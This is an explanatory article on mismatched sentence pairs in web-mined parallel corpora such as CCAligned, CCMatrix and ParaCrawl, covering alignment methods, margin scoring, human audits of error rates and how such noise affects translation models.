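# Mismatched sentence pairs in web-scraped parallel corpora and what models learn from them

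## How does web text become sentence pairs, and how do mismatches get in?

A parallel corpus, or bitext, is a collection of sentences in one language, each paired with its supposed translation in another. Machine translation systems learn mainly from such pairs, and researchers also use them for other multilingual tasks. Some well-known corpora come from institutions that employ translators, such as the European Parliament and the United Nations. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues noted in *CCMatrix* (2019) that this material is formal and mostly political. For other subjects, and for most languages, developers turn to the web, where many sites publish the same page in several languages.

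Software finds, matches and cleans the sentence pairs, and nobody reads through the results. In some pairs, called misaligned pairs, the two sides do not say the same thing. A complete mismatch joins two sentences with unrelated content. In a partial mismatch, the two sides share most of their content but differ in a name, number, date or phrase, or one side lacks a clause that the other has.

Why this matters follows from how a translation model learns. During training the model receives a source sentence *x* and has to predict the target sentence *y* one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a paper on a multilingual sentence encoder, gives the standard objective:

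$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, *T* is the length of the target sentence, and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the token. Training makes the sum smaller by raising the probability of whatever target sentence the corpus supplies. The formula has no term for whether *y* translates *x*, so training pushes the model towards the words of a wrong target just as it does for a correct one.

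Researchers on this subject often measure translation quality with BLEU and COMET. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences, usually up to four words long, it shares with a human reference translation. It is quick to compute but coarse, and Steingrímsson, Loftsson and Way (2023) note in *SentAlign* that researchers do not consider it reliable for single sentences. COMET is a family of neural models trained to predict the rating a human judge would give a translation. Some versions need a human reference, while others use only the source and the translation.

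### From the crawl to matching pages

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk. CCAligned and CCMatrix, two very large corpora from researchers at Facebook, start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of more than 2 billion pages every month. ParaCrawl, a European project, used Common Crawl statistics to find web domains with enough text in both English and a second language, and then crawled those domains itself (Bañón, Chen and colleagues, *ParaCrawl*, 2020). For German, it found 19,616 domains with at least 100 kilobytes of text in the two languages. For Maltese, it lowered the minimum to 20 kilobytes and found 438. The extra crawling was useful because Common Crawl contained only 5% of a collection of useful pages in an exploratory check. MaCoCu, a later EU-funded project for smaller European languages, crawled whole top-level domains, such as the national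 ones for Croatia and Iceland (Bañón, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues, *MaCoCu*, 2022).

Next, software strips the formatting from each page and a language identifier labels the text. CCAligned and CCMatrix use fastText, a small classifier that works from short runs of characters and recognises up to 176 languages. CCAligned gives each page one label, for its dominant language, even if the menus are in one language and the articles in another.

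After that, the methods differ. *CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) matches pages by their web addresses. If one address ends in "lang=en" and another, otherwise identical, ends in "lang=fr", the two pages form a pair, as long as those markers agree with the pages' language labels. The rule checks the language of the text but not its content. It produced 392 million page pairs from 169.4 billion crawled documents.

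The rule works surprisingly well. El-Kishky and colleagues had three bilingual raters check each of 180 page pairs, covering six languages paired with English. The majority accepted 84.4% of the pairs. Of those that failed, 40% had changed on the live web since the crawl or now redirected to another page, and 20% had one side much shorter than the other. In another 10%, only the titles and menus differed in language, and the remaining 30% were not comparable for various reasons. After raters reassessed the changed and shortened pages, the accepted share rose to 94.5%. This is a fair measure of page matching but is less reassuring about sentence matching, because a page and its abridged version can count as a correct pair and still contain many sentences with no counterpart.

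Mismatches can also arise when paired pages were captured at different times. When a web address appeared in several of the 68 snapshots, which span 2013 to 2020, El-Kishky and colleagues kept the longest copy. They chose separately for each address, so an English page may date from one year and its French counterpart from another. If the pages list prices or opening hours, this could turn a good translation into a partial mismatch. How often this happens is unknown.

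ParaCrawl matched pages by comparing their text. A machine translation system translated each foreign-language page into English, and a second program scored the translation against the English pages by their shared words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. MaCoCu used updated versions of the same tools. Its second release added a more precise page matcher, and the English–Turkish corpus shrank from 3.8 million sentence pairs to 1.5 million.

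Even so, matched pages of this kind often don't correspond line by line. Al Ghussin, Zhang and van Genabith (2023), in *Exploring Paracrawl for Document-level Neural Machine Translation*, looked for whole paragraphs that corresponded sentence for sentence and in the same order. They began with 147 million automatically aligned German–English sentence pairs and kept 11.7 million. They also removed repeated paragraphs and paragraphs of a single sentence, so part of that loss was not due to errors.

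### Matching sentences within a page pair

Given two matching pages, an aligner has to match their sentences. Steingrímsson and colleagues describe this task as finding a path through a grid, with the source sentences along one axis and the target sentences along the other. The path runs mostly diagonally, pairing one source sentence with one target sentence, but it has to bend where a translator merged two sentences, split one or left one out.

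Aligners differ in the evidence they use. The oldest method here, from Gale and Church, uses only length, because long passages tend to have long translations. Hunalign adds a bilingual dictionary. Bleualign translates the foreign side and compares the result with the English side using a BLEU score. Vecalign compares numerical representations of meaning, which the next part explains. None of them is perfect even on real translations. Steingrímsson and colleagues tested six aligners on a hand-aligned German–French test set and scored them by F1, which combines the share of proposed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the tool finds. When only exact matches counted, the scores ranged from 0.67 for Hunalign to 0.93 for their own tool.

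A very common fault at this step occurs when a translator splits one English sentence into two and the aligner picks up only one of them. Half the meaning of the English sentence then has no counterpart in the pair, even though the page match and the translation were both correct.

Cleaning is the last step. Bañón, Chen and colleagues designed the earlier steps to catch as many true pairs as possible, even though this let in many bad ones, and then relied on a scoring tool, Bicleaner, to remove the bad ones. For German–English, cleaning cut the corpus from about 5.04 billion pairs to 36.9 million, less than 1% of the original. Because so few pairs are kept, the published corpus depends heavily on what Bicleaner can detect, and annotators have since found faults in all four of the corpora after cleaning.

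### Matching sentences with no pages at all

CCMatrix searches for sentence pairs without matching pages first. Schwenk and colleagues reasoned that a method limited to matched pages cannot find translations that appear on unrelated sites. They took 32.7 billion unique sentences in 38 languages from ten Common Crawl snapshots and compared every sentence in one language with every sentence in another. For Japanese and Russian alone, this required about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, which is feasible only with heavily compressed data and many graphics processors. The search produced 4.5 billion sentence pairs.

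| Corpus | Source of pages | Page matching | Sentence matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 68 Common Crawl snapshots | Addresses identical apart from the language marker | Embedding similarity, within the page pair |
| CCMatrix | 10 Common Crawl snapshots | None | Margin score, across the whole crawl |
| ParaCrawl | Its own crawl of bilingual sites; later also the Internet Archive | Machine translation into English, then word overlap | Mainly Bleualign, within the page pair |
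| MaCoCu | Its own crawl of selected top-level domains | Updated ParaCrawl tools | Updated ParaCrawl tools |

When sentences are paired across a whole crawl instead of within matched pages, the only evidence that they are translations is how similar they are in isolation. Matched pages also provide evidence from position, since the third sentence of a paragraph probably translates the third sentence of the corresponding paragraph.

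Schwenk and colleagues also cleaned the text before matching it. They removed duplicate paragraphs and kept only documents with low perplexity, meaning that a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict them well. The perplexity filter checks each language separately, so it favours well-written text but doesn't test whether two sentences are translations of each other.

Both designs remain in use. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) used both CCMatrix and CCAligned, and described the page-first method as fast and highly precise. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, returned to comparing all sentences with one another.

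### Sentence embeddings and the margin score

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. LASER, the tool behind CCAligned and CCMatrix, produces 1,024 numbers per sentence. In *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) train a translation system with an encoder, which converts the source sentence into one list of numbers, and a decoder, which generates the translation from that list. The same encoder handles all languages and receives no signal about the input language. After training, they discard the decoder and keep the encoder, which produces similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, whatever the language. LaBSE, another widely used encoder, covers 109 languages.

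The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Artetxe and Schwenk show that false matches can get in when each French sentence is paired with its closest English one and the pair is kept if its cosine exceeds a fixed number. One French sentence in their data lists tea, rice, sugar, tobacco, camphor, fruit and silk as farm products. Its nearest English neighbour lists wheat, sugar beets, potatoes, cotton and other crops, so it is not a translation, but the pair's cosine is 0.818. Another French sentence and its correct English translation have a cosine of 0.737, so any cut-off low enough to keep that pair also keeps the false one.

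The neighbours give the false pair away. For the farm sentence the next three candidates score 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, so the winner hardly stands out from a crowd of sentences about crops. For the other sentence the runners-up score 0.499, 0.498 and 0.488. Artetxe and Schwenk therefore divide a pair's similarity by the average similarity of each sentence to its nearest neighbours in the other language:

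$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a(x) + a(y)\right)}, \qquad a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in N(x)} \cos(x,v)$$

In this formula, called the margin score, $N(x)$ is the set of the *k* sentences in the other language closest to *x*, $a(x)$ is the average cosine between *x* and those sentences, and $a(y)$ is the same average for *y*. If we count only the French sentences' neighbours, the false pair scores 0.818 / 0.814, or about 1.00, and the correct pair scores 0.737 / 0.556, or about 1.33, so the correct pair now ranks higher. On a standard mining test, in which 2 to 3% of the sentences have a translation, switching to the margin score raised F1 for English–German from 77.0 to 94.8 out of 100. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) still gives the poor calibration of fixed cosine cut-offs as the reason for using margin scoring.

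So the margin score is good at rejecting sentences that merely share a topic, but less good at rejecting near-copies. Suppose a Dutch sentence means "The meeting takes place on Friday the 28th of May", and its four nearest English neighbours (*k* = 4) are those in the table below. The cosines are invented for illustration, and their average is 0.79. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the cosines between each English sentence and its own nearest neighbours also average 0.79.

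| English candidate | Cosine | Margin score |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting takes place on Friday the 28th of May. | 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.79 = 1.16 |
| The meeting takes place on Friday the 12th of May. | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.79 = 1.14 |
| The committee meets every Friday in spring. | 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.79 = 0.89 |
| The shop closes early on Fridays. | 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.79 = 0.81 |

CCMatrix kept pairs with a margin score above 1.06, and both versions of the meeting sentence pass that threshold. The true translation scores slightly higher when it is in the crawl. If it is missing and a sentence with a cosine of 0.60 becomes the fourth neighbour, the Dutch sentence's neighbours average 0.71, the denominator falls to 0.75, and the pair with the wrong date scores 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.20, which is higher than the true translation scored before. Because the margin measures how far a candidate stands out from its neighbours,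 a near-copy scores best when the correct sentence is missing. Schwenk and colleagues used *k* = 16, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

Schwenk and colleagues' procedure for English could also introduce mismatches. The 8.7 billion English sentences did not fit into one search index, so the team split them over three and searched each in turn. When a foreign sentence had a good match in more than one index, they kept the alternatives, reasoning sensibly that a sentence can have several valid translations. But one of those alternatives could be a near-copy of the correct translation with a different date.

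Encoders that separate such sentences better tend to produce more useful mined text. The older test of mining quality, xsim, measures how often an encoder picks the wrong partner within a small set of translated sentences. Those sentences have little in common, and for many language pairs the error rate quickly drops to zero. In *xSIM++*, Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) made the test harder by adding more than 43,000 altered copies of 997 English sentences. In one copy, a tennis player wins 98% of net points instead of 88%. Others swap names or insert a "not". They then mined text in ten low-resource languages (languages with little usable training text) with 110 encoder versions in all, trained a translation system on each result, and compared how well the two tests predicted the BLEU scores. In comparisons of two encoders, xsim picked the better one 35% of the time and xSIM++ 72%.

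Newer encoders train on such cases directly. *Omnilingual SONAR* uses an LLM, a large general-purpose text model, to write near-misses. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these include a negated version and one with 12 units, and the encoder learns to push them away from the true translation. But the encoder's training data includes mined sentence pairs as well as human translations, so errors that survive one round of mining and filtering can affect the encoder used in the next.

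This approach can fail almost completely for languages that the encoders represent poorly. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) reports an attempt to mine scanned archival documents in extremely low-resource languages. On a language pair where the best encoder did comparatively well, global mining reached an F1 of about 0.06 and page-by-page mining about 0.13 (1 is perfect).

### The kinds of error

Van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025) give the clearest classification of the results in *Quality Beyond A Glance*. They hired professional annotators to judge samples from all four corpora, and their instructions illustrate each fault with variations on one sentence, "The meeting takes place on Friday the 28th of May." Both sides of each pair are in English here, as in the instructions, but in a corpus the second would be in the other language.

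| Fault | Second sentence | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The meeting takes place on Friday. | Partial |
| Replaced content | The meeting takes place on Friday the 12th of May. | Partial |
| Complete misalignment | We had a great party last week. | Complete |

Content goes missing when a sentence is split in translation and the aligner matches only one half. Content is replaced when the aligner pairs two sentences that have the same wording except for one detail. The instructions give further examples, with Turkey in one sentence and Greece in the other, or tickets for 500 euros and tickets for 400. Such sentences are common on the web because shops, travel sites and event calendars reuse templates.

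Van Noord and colleagues separate these faults from several others that also make a pair bad. A sentence may be in the wrong language or a mixture of two. It may be boilerplate, such as a cookie notice, which can be correctly translated and still teach a model little. Or it may be a poor translation of the right sentence, such as "Meeting take place Friday 28 May", which is clumsy but gives the correct day and date. Annotators checked the language first, then the content, then the quality of the translation, and stopped at the first fault. The distinction matters in practice because a language identifier can catch text in the wrong language, and someone reading only one side can spot a cookie notice or broken grammar, but neither check can reveal replaced content.

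Mismatches can be hard to spot. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (Meng, Wu and Monz, 2024) gives an example from ParaCrawl in which the English sentence "Alcohol poisoning is the biggest cause of death" is paired with a Dutch sentence that means "Hunting is the biggest cause of death." In a second pair, the English text is about comparing flight prices from over 400 airlines, while the German text advertises cheap flights from Zurich with European low-cost carriers. Both texts come from the same travel company and concern the same destination. The German text looks like a local version of the advertisement, written for customers in Switzerland, and may not have been meant as a translation.

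Meng and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much meaning the two sides of misaligned pairs share. Real misaligned pairs from ParaCrawl averaged 3.1, compared with 1.2 for pairs made by shuffling sentences at random. The misaligned pairs that remain in a published corpus therefore look much more like translations than random pairs do, as one would expect after several rounds of selection for similarity.

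Such mismatches are hard to notice. The sentence about hunting is recognisably Dutch, about as long as its English partner, and ordinary for a web page. An editor who read only the Dutch column of the corpus, or only the English one, would find nothing wrong. The error shows only when the two sentences are compared, and even then four of the five Dutch words correctly translate "is the biggest cause of death."

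## How common are mismatched pairs?

To estimate how many pairs in a corpus are misaligned, someone who reads both languages has to check a sample, usually 100 to 250 pairs out of thousands or millions. The share of wrong translations that auditors found ranges from zero for some languages in some corpora to 95% for others. In the most detailed audit, which covered four corpora and eleven European languages, the average share of misaligned pairs was between 19% and 42%, depending on the corpus.

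### From raw crawls to released corpora

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, read 200 German–English pairs from the raw 2016 ParaCrawl data and judged 41% misaligned. Only 23% were fine, even by a lenient standard that accepted a row of navigation links ("first", "prev.", "next", "last") paired with their German equivalents. In another 23%, at least one side was in the wrong language. The rest were mostly untranslated copies and very short fragments. These pairs had not yet gone through ParaCrawl's cleaning step, so the 41% applies to the aligner's output, not to the corpus that developers download.

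*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell et al., 2021) is the widest survey of released corpora. Its 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora, counting each language or language pair in a dataset separately. Of these, 106 were parallel: 65 from CCAligned, 21 from ParaCrawl and 20 from WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs mined from Wikipedia with LASER. For each corpus, one volunteer read 100 lines, or all of them if there were fewer. Where nobody spoke the language, volunteers made educated guesses with dictionaries and web searches. Volunteers were asked to be forgiving and to accept a pair that conveyed large parts of the meaning.

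| Corpus | Correct | Incorrect translation | Wrong language or not language | Incorrect translation, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 29% | 41% | 32% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% | 8% | 47% |

The first three columns of figures weight every language equally, and the last gives more weight to languages with more sentences. "Incorrect translation" means that both sides are in the right language but the content is wrong, whether the aligner or a translator caused the error.

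Weighting by size raises the correct share of CCAligned from 29% to 54%. This gain comes entirely from a drop in text that is in the wrong language or in no language, from 41% to 14%. Incorrect translations become slightly more common. So in CCAligned, major languages have a much smaller share of wrong-language and non-language text, but not a smaller share of misaligned pairs.

The first version of the paper, which Caswell, Kreutzer and colleagues (2021) released under the same title, lists the results for each language. In ParaCrawl, incorrect translations made up 4% of the Polish sample, 10% of the French, 13% of the German, 38% of the Italian, 46% of the Dutch and 62% of the Sinhala. In CCAligned the figure was 0% for Swedish and 60% for Italian, and in WikiMatrix it was 95% for both Tajik and Low German. The Italian and Dutch results are surprising because both languages have tens of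 millions of pairs in ParaCrawl. Their samples also scored badly in every other parallel corpus where volunteers checked them. The data may be worse for those languages, but with only one rater per sentence, a strict rater would produce the same pattern.

Many of the wrong pairs looked like translations. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true at the time. Such pairs are unsurprising in WikiMatrix because Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are often separate texts with similar sentences.

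### The best and worst parts of a corpus

An average can hide big differences within a corpus. In *Quality Does Matter*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) studied English–Sinhala, English–Tamil and Sinhala–Tamil pairs from four corpora, including NLLB, which is very large and was mined with LASER-3, a later version of LASER. They ranked the sentence pairs by LASER-3 similarity and drew 250 from the top 25,000, 250 from the bottom 25,000 and 250 at random from the whole corpus. Three translators judged each pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which both languages were right but the translation was completely wrong.

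| Corpus and language pair | Top 25,000 | Random | Bottom 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned, English–Sinhala | 0.3 | 8.9 | 60.4 |
| CCAligned, English–Tamil | 0.4 | 25.9 | 45.5 |
| CCMatrix, English–Sinhala | 0.1 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| CCMatrix, English–Tamil | 3.6 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| NLLB, English–Sinhala | 19.1 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| NLLB, English–Tamil | 11.1 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| WikiMatrix, English–Sinhala | 16.3 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
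| WikiMatrix, English–Tamil | 46.1 | 91.9 | 88.7 |

Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that random samples can mislead because they make a corpus look worse than its best part. That matters to someone who plans to train only on the best part, but a random sample still represents the corpus as a whole. The top 25,000 pairs are less than a thousandth of NLLB's 42.6 million English–Tamil pairs. Outside CCAligned, the random sample was about as bad as the sample of the lowest-scoring pairs, so the similarity score picked out a small group of good pairs but did little to sort the rest.

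The highest-ranked pairs also have problems. More than half of the top English–Tamil sample from CCMatrix was text copied wholly or mostly from one side to the other, because copying produces a high similarity score. The top-ranked part of NLLB contained a lot of religious text, and in one pair the English sentence "God is All-knowing All-aware" is aligned with a Sinhala sentence that means "Our teacher the Lord Buddha is all-knowing."

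There are probably more partial mismatches than the table shows. Ranathunga and colleagues classed translations that add or omit content as low-quality but correct, so a pair with a missing clause could count as correct.

### Partial and complete mismatches

Van Noord and colleagues measured partial and complete mismatches separately, classifying alignment faults as missing content, replaced content or complete misalignment. They hired two professional translators for each of eleven languages paired with English (Albanian, Bosnian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Icelandic, Macedonian, Maltese, Montenegrin, Serbian, Slovenian and Turkish). The translators judged 200 pairs from every corpus available in their language, in random order and without knowing which corpus a pair came from. They labelled another 200 pairs per language twice to measure agreement.

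| Corpus | Languages | Reasonable translation | Missing content | Replaced content | Complete mismatch | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu, second release | 11 | 63.7% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| ParaCrawl | 5 | 51.1% | 9.6% | 13.4% | 4.1% | 27.1% |
| CCMatrix | 8 | 37.8% | 13.1% | 17.9% | 10.9% | 41.9% |
| CCAligned | 9 | 31.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 32.9% |

The remaining pairs were in the wrong language, mixed two languages, contained boilerplate or were poor translations of the right sentence. CCAligned has the fewest reasonable translations mainly because it has more of these other faults. CCMatrix has the most misaligned pairs, as one might expect from a method that does not take into account which page a sentence came from.

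Partial mismatches outnumber complete ones in all four corpora. The shares are about 23% partial and 4% complete in ParaCrawl, 16% and 2% in MaCoCu, and 31% and 11% in CCMatrix. In CCAligned they are 17.5% and 15.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. That gap also depends on Albanian, where the translators marked 69 of the 200 CCAligned pairs as missing content and none as a complete mismatch. In the four languages that all the corpora cover (Bulgarian, Croatian, Icelandic and Slovenian), complete mismatches are more common than partial ones in CCAligned, at 19.0% to 15.5%, while partial mismatches remain more common in the other three corpora.

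CCAligned may differ because its developers did no further filtering after they matched the sentences. MaCoCu offers better evidence that cleaning changes the mix of mismatches, because both of its releases come from the same crawl. In the same four languages, complete mismatches fell from 15.8% of pairs in the first release to 2.0% in the second, which was better processed. Partial mismatches fell only from 28.4% to 17.1%, so they make up about nine out of ten misaligned pairs in the second release.

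Mismatch rates differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In the second MaCoCu release, 6% of the Maltese pairs had one of the three alignment faults, compared with 41% of the Turkish pairs, down from 81% in the first release. In CCMatrix, content had been replaced in 89 of the 200 Icelandic pairs examined.

Two papers attribute CCAligned figures to CCMatrix, so it is worth checking which corpus a figure describes. In their introduction, van Noord and colleagues give 31% as the share of acceptable translations in CCMatrix, but their detailed results show that the figure belongs to CCAligned. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2024) attributes to CCMatrix the 32% of incorrect translations that Kreutzer and colleagues found in CCAligned.

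### How far to trust the numbers

Even professional translators often disagreed about the same pair. Van Noord and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs that both annotators labeled the same, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two Serbian annotators agreed on 80.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.71. The Maltese annotators agreed on 55%, but their kappa was only 0.22, which implies they would have agreed on about 42% by chance. The kappa for Montenegrin was almost as low, at 0.23, and those for the other languages were between 0.30 and 0.60.

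These kappa values cover all eight labels, so disagreeing over whether a translation is poor or reasonable lowers them as much as disagreeing over whether the pair is misaligned. When two annotators disagreed, van Noord and colleagues picked one of the labels at random. The averages over many languages are therefore more trustworthy than the figures for Maltese or Montenegrin alone. Ranathunga and colleagues instead measured agreement as a correlation between evaluators and got 0.40 to 0.57. Kreutzer and colleagues had one rater per sentence, but for ten CCAligned languages they compared ratings from people who knew the language with ratings from people who did not. The two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a pair was correct.

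Sample size matters less. If 30% of a sample of 200 pairs is misaligned, the true rate is probably within about 6 points of that. For all 1,000 ParaCrawl pairs together, the margin is about 3 points. Sampling error can't explain the gap between 19% in MaCoCu and 42% in CCMatrix.

How a study defines a mismatch can make a bigger difference. For English–Bulgarian ParaCrawl, Caswell and colleagues found 95% of pairs correct. Van Noord and colleagues, probably using a later release, found only 50.5% reasonable and 32% misaligned. Most of those misaligned pairs were partial mismatches, which a forgiving rater might accept. If only complete mismatches count, the misaligned share drops to 5.5%, close to the 4.9% that Caswell and colleagues labelled incorrect translations.

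That explanation doesn't fit Turkish in CCAligned, the only other combination of corpus and language in both audits. There, the supposedly more forgiving audit has the higher figure, with 44.5% incorrect translations against 30% of pairs with alignment faults in the other audit. In the later audit, the two Turkish annotators gave the same label to only 45% of pairs, so differences between raters may matter as much as definitions.

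Van Noord and colleagues' rule that annotators stop at the first fault also leaves some mismatches uncounted. In CCAligned, 13% of pairs failed the language check, so annotators didn't judge their content. Among the pairs that passed, about 38% were misaligned, a rate closer to CCMatrix's.

The largest gap in these audits is coverage. WikiMatrix has 1,620 language pairs, 78 of them with English, and Kreutzer and colleagues checked 20 of those 78. For CCMatrix, van Noord and colleagues covered eight European languages, and Ranathunga and colleagues added Sinhala and Tamil. None of these audits covered CCMatrix in German, French, Chinese or Japanese, although far more data is available for those languages. Nearly all the audited language pairs include English.

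### Newer corpora

Newer audits suggest that some very large collections contain almost nothing usable for the smallest languages. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) examined corpora for Lombard, an endangered language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker labelled 100 pairs from each corpus. NLLB supposedly holds 8.7 million English–Lombard pairs, more than two for every speaker of a mainly oral language, but only 1% of its sample was usable. The other 99% includes text in other languages and strings of symbols as well as wrong translations, so it is not a misalignment rate.

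The same speaker found 25% of the English–Lombard pairs in WikiMatrix usable. In Piötòst, a hand-cleaned subset of WikiMatrix, 11% of the pairs in the Italian–Lombard sample were still wrong. By contrast, 99% of the English–Lombard sample from OLDI Seed, a small curated corpus, was usable. Sicilian has a similar problem. *Climbing the Ladder* (2026), a project on Sicilian translation, describes a training set of 15,848 pairs that one of its authors made by rescoring NLLB pairs and filtering out poor ones and Corsican text. That figure counts only the pairs that were kept, so it does not give an error rate.

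The evidence on sentence pairs from HPLT, a European project with some of the largest recent releases, comes from automatic tools. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that 80% of the pairs in the second release score between 0.8 and 1 on Bicleaner AI, a neural version of Bicleaner, and takes this as a sign of high quality. But Bicleaner AI is also part of the pipeline that produced the corpus, so pairs with errors it can't detect will also get high scores. People inspected samples in 22 languages, but these were monolingual documents, so they did not compare translations. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes the next release, which has about 1.1 billion sentence pairs covering 28 European languages and English. Its developers again used Bicleaner AI as the final filter and tested the pairs by training translation models on them.

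Official documents are much easier to align than general web pages, which rarely have such consistent structure. In *UPRPRC* (2025), a project that rebuilt a parallel corpus from United Nations documents, three LLM judges rated between 94% and 99% of the alignments correct. The project also had people check 100 pairs, using only the English side of the data. The judges' ratings are weak evidence of how often pairs from general web pages match.

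### Machine translation on the web

A machine-translated sentence may convey everything in the original, so it is not necessarily a mismatch, but it makes the counts harder to interpret. In van Noord and colleagues' audit, the Albanian annotators labelled 84 of 200 MaCoCu pairs as boilerplate, and later explained that these included text that looked machine-translated but was mostly good.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated the extent of machine translation on the web by grouping CCMatrix sentences that translate one another. Of 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, 57.1% belonged to groups spanning at least three languages. This figure is only an indirect sign of machine translation, though people sometimes read it as the machine-translated share of the web. Human translators also produce multilingual pages,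 and the figure covers only sentences for which mining had found a translation, in crawls from 2017 to 2020.

Translation quality was lower in larger groups, which suggests machine translation. Pairs from groups of two languages averaged 74.5 on a COMET model that needs no human reference, while pairs from groups of eight or more averaged 68.3. Large groups were most common in languages with little data. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data belonged to groups of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Much of the text came from low-quality English articles, which site owners had probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

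Mining may increase the share of machine translations in a corpus. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER gives machine translations a cosine similarity about 3 points higher than it gives human translations of the same sentences, on a scale where 100 is identical. A miner that ranks candidates by LASER similarity will tend to select machine output when both are available.

It is still unclear how much machine translation remains in later crawls. For its second release, HPLT removed pages whose code indicated machine translation, and a classifier then labelled 3.3% of the remaining English documents as machine-translated. That figure is a poor guide to other languages, because the bulk translation that Thompson and colleagues describe is mostly from English into languages with much less text of their own.

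## How much do mismatched pairs lower translation quality?

Researchers measure the effect of mismatched pairs by mixing a known number of them into clean parallel text, training a translation model on the mixture, and comparing its BLEU score with that of a model trained on clean text. Neural systems usually lose less than one BLEU point when a tenth of the pairs are mismatched, and have lost from about 2 to about 8 points when half are. A noisy corpus can still be worth using because it usually adds correct pairs as well.

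### Random mismatches

Older translation systems tolerated mismatched pairs well. *The Impact of Sentence Alignment Errors on Phrase-Based Machine Translation Performance* (Goutte, Carpuat and Foster, 2012) tested a phrase-based statistical system, which counts how often short phrases in two languages appear in matching sentences and builds translations from the most common pairings. The team started with 8.2 million French–English sentence pairs from the records of the Canadian Parliament, about 0.5% of them misaligned, and shuffled the English sides of 10% to 90% of the pairs. BLEU fell only from 37.59 to 37.31 with 30% of the pairs shuffled, and to 36.13 with 70% shuffled.

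The system tolerated mismatched pairs because it counted how often phrases were paired. The correct translation of a French phrase recurs in many sentences, while shuffled pairs link the phrase to different English words each time. Each wrong pairing therefore stays rare, and the correct one keeps the highest count. Goutte and colleagues found that deleting the false pairs slightly lowered the score, except at very high noise levels. The system also learned from the English side which word sequences are fluent, which it could do even from misaligned pairs because their English was still good.

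Noise hurt neural systems more than statistical ones. Khayrallah and Koehn trained German-to-English systems of both kinds on the same clean corpus, then added noise equal to between 5% and 100% of the clean data. Without noise, the neural system scored 27.2 and the statistical one 24.0. The table shows how the scores changed when there was as much noise as clean data.

| Noise added | Neural | Statistical |
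|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs with one side shuffled | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Raw ParaCrawl data | −9.9 | +1.2 |
| German sentences copied to the English side | −24.0 | −2.9 |

All the clean data stayed in the training set, so the false pairs alone account for the 1.9-point loss. Smaller amounts of shuffled pairs also lowered the neural system's score, by 0.7 points when they equaled 5% of the clean data and by 1.1 points when they equaled 50%.

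Mismatched pairs probably aren't the main cause of the 9.9-point drop. About 4% of the pairs in Khayrallah and Koehn's sample of the raw crawl were untranslated copies. When they added copies equal to 5% of the clean data, the neural model's score dropped by 9.6 points because it learned to repeat its German input. Adding as much raw web text as clean text brings in copies equal to roughly 4% of the clean data, which could account for most of the 9.9-point drop.

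### Mismatches that resemble translations

Goutte and colleagues thought shuffled pairs were harsher than real mismatches. A real misaligned pair often contains some matching phrases that a system can learn from, whereas a shuffled pair contains almost none. They also considered it implausible that real errors would be systematic enough to make a system translate badly.

Meng and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Shuffled pairs are easy to detect, so filters can remove many of them before training. In their tests, LASER distinguished shuffled pairs from clean ones with 76% accuracy, but it and three other filters did little better than guessing on mismatches that shared meaning with the source. An experiment with shuffled pairs therefore measures the damage from errors that cleaning can largely remove and leaves out the errors that remain in released corpora.

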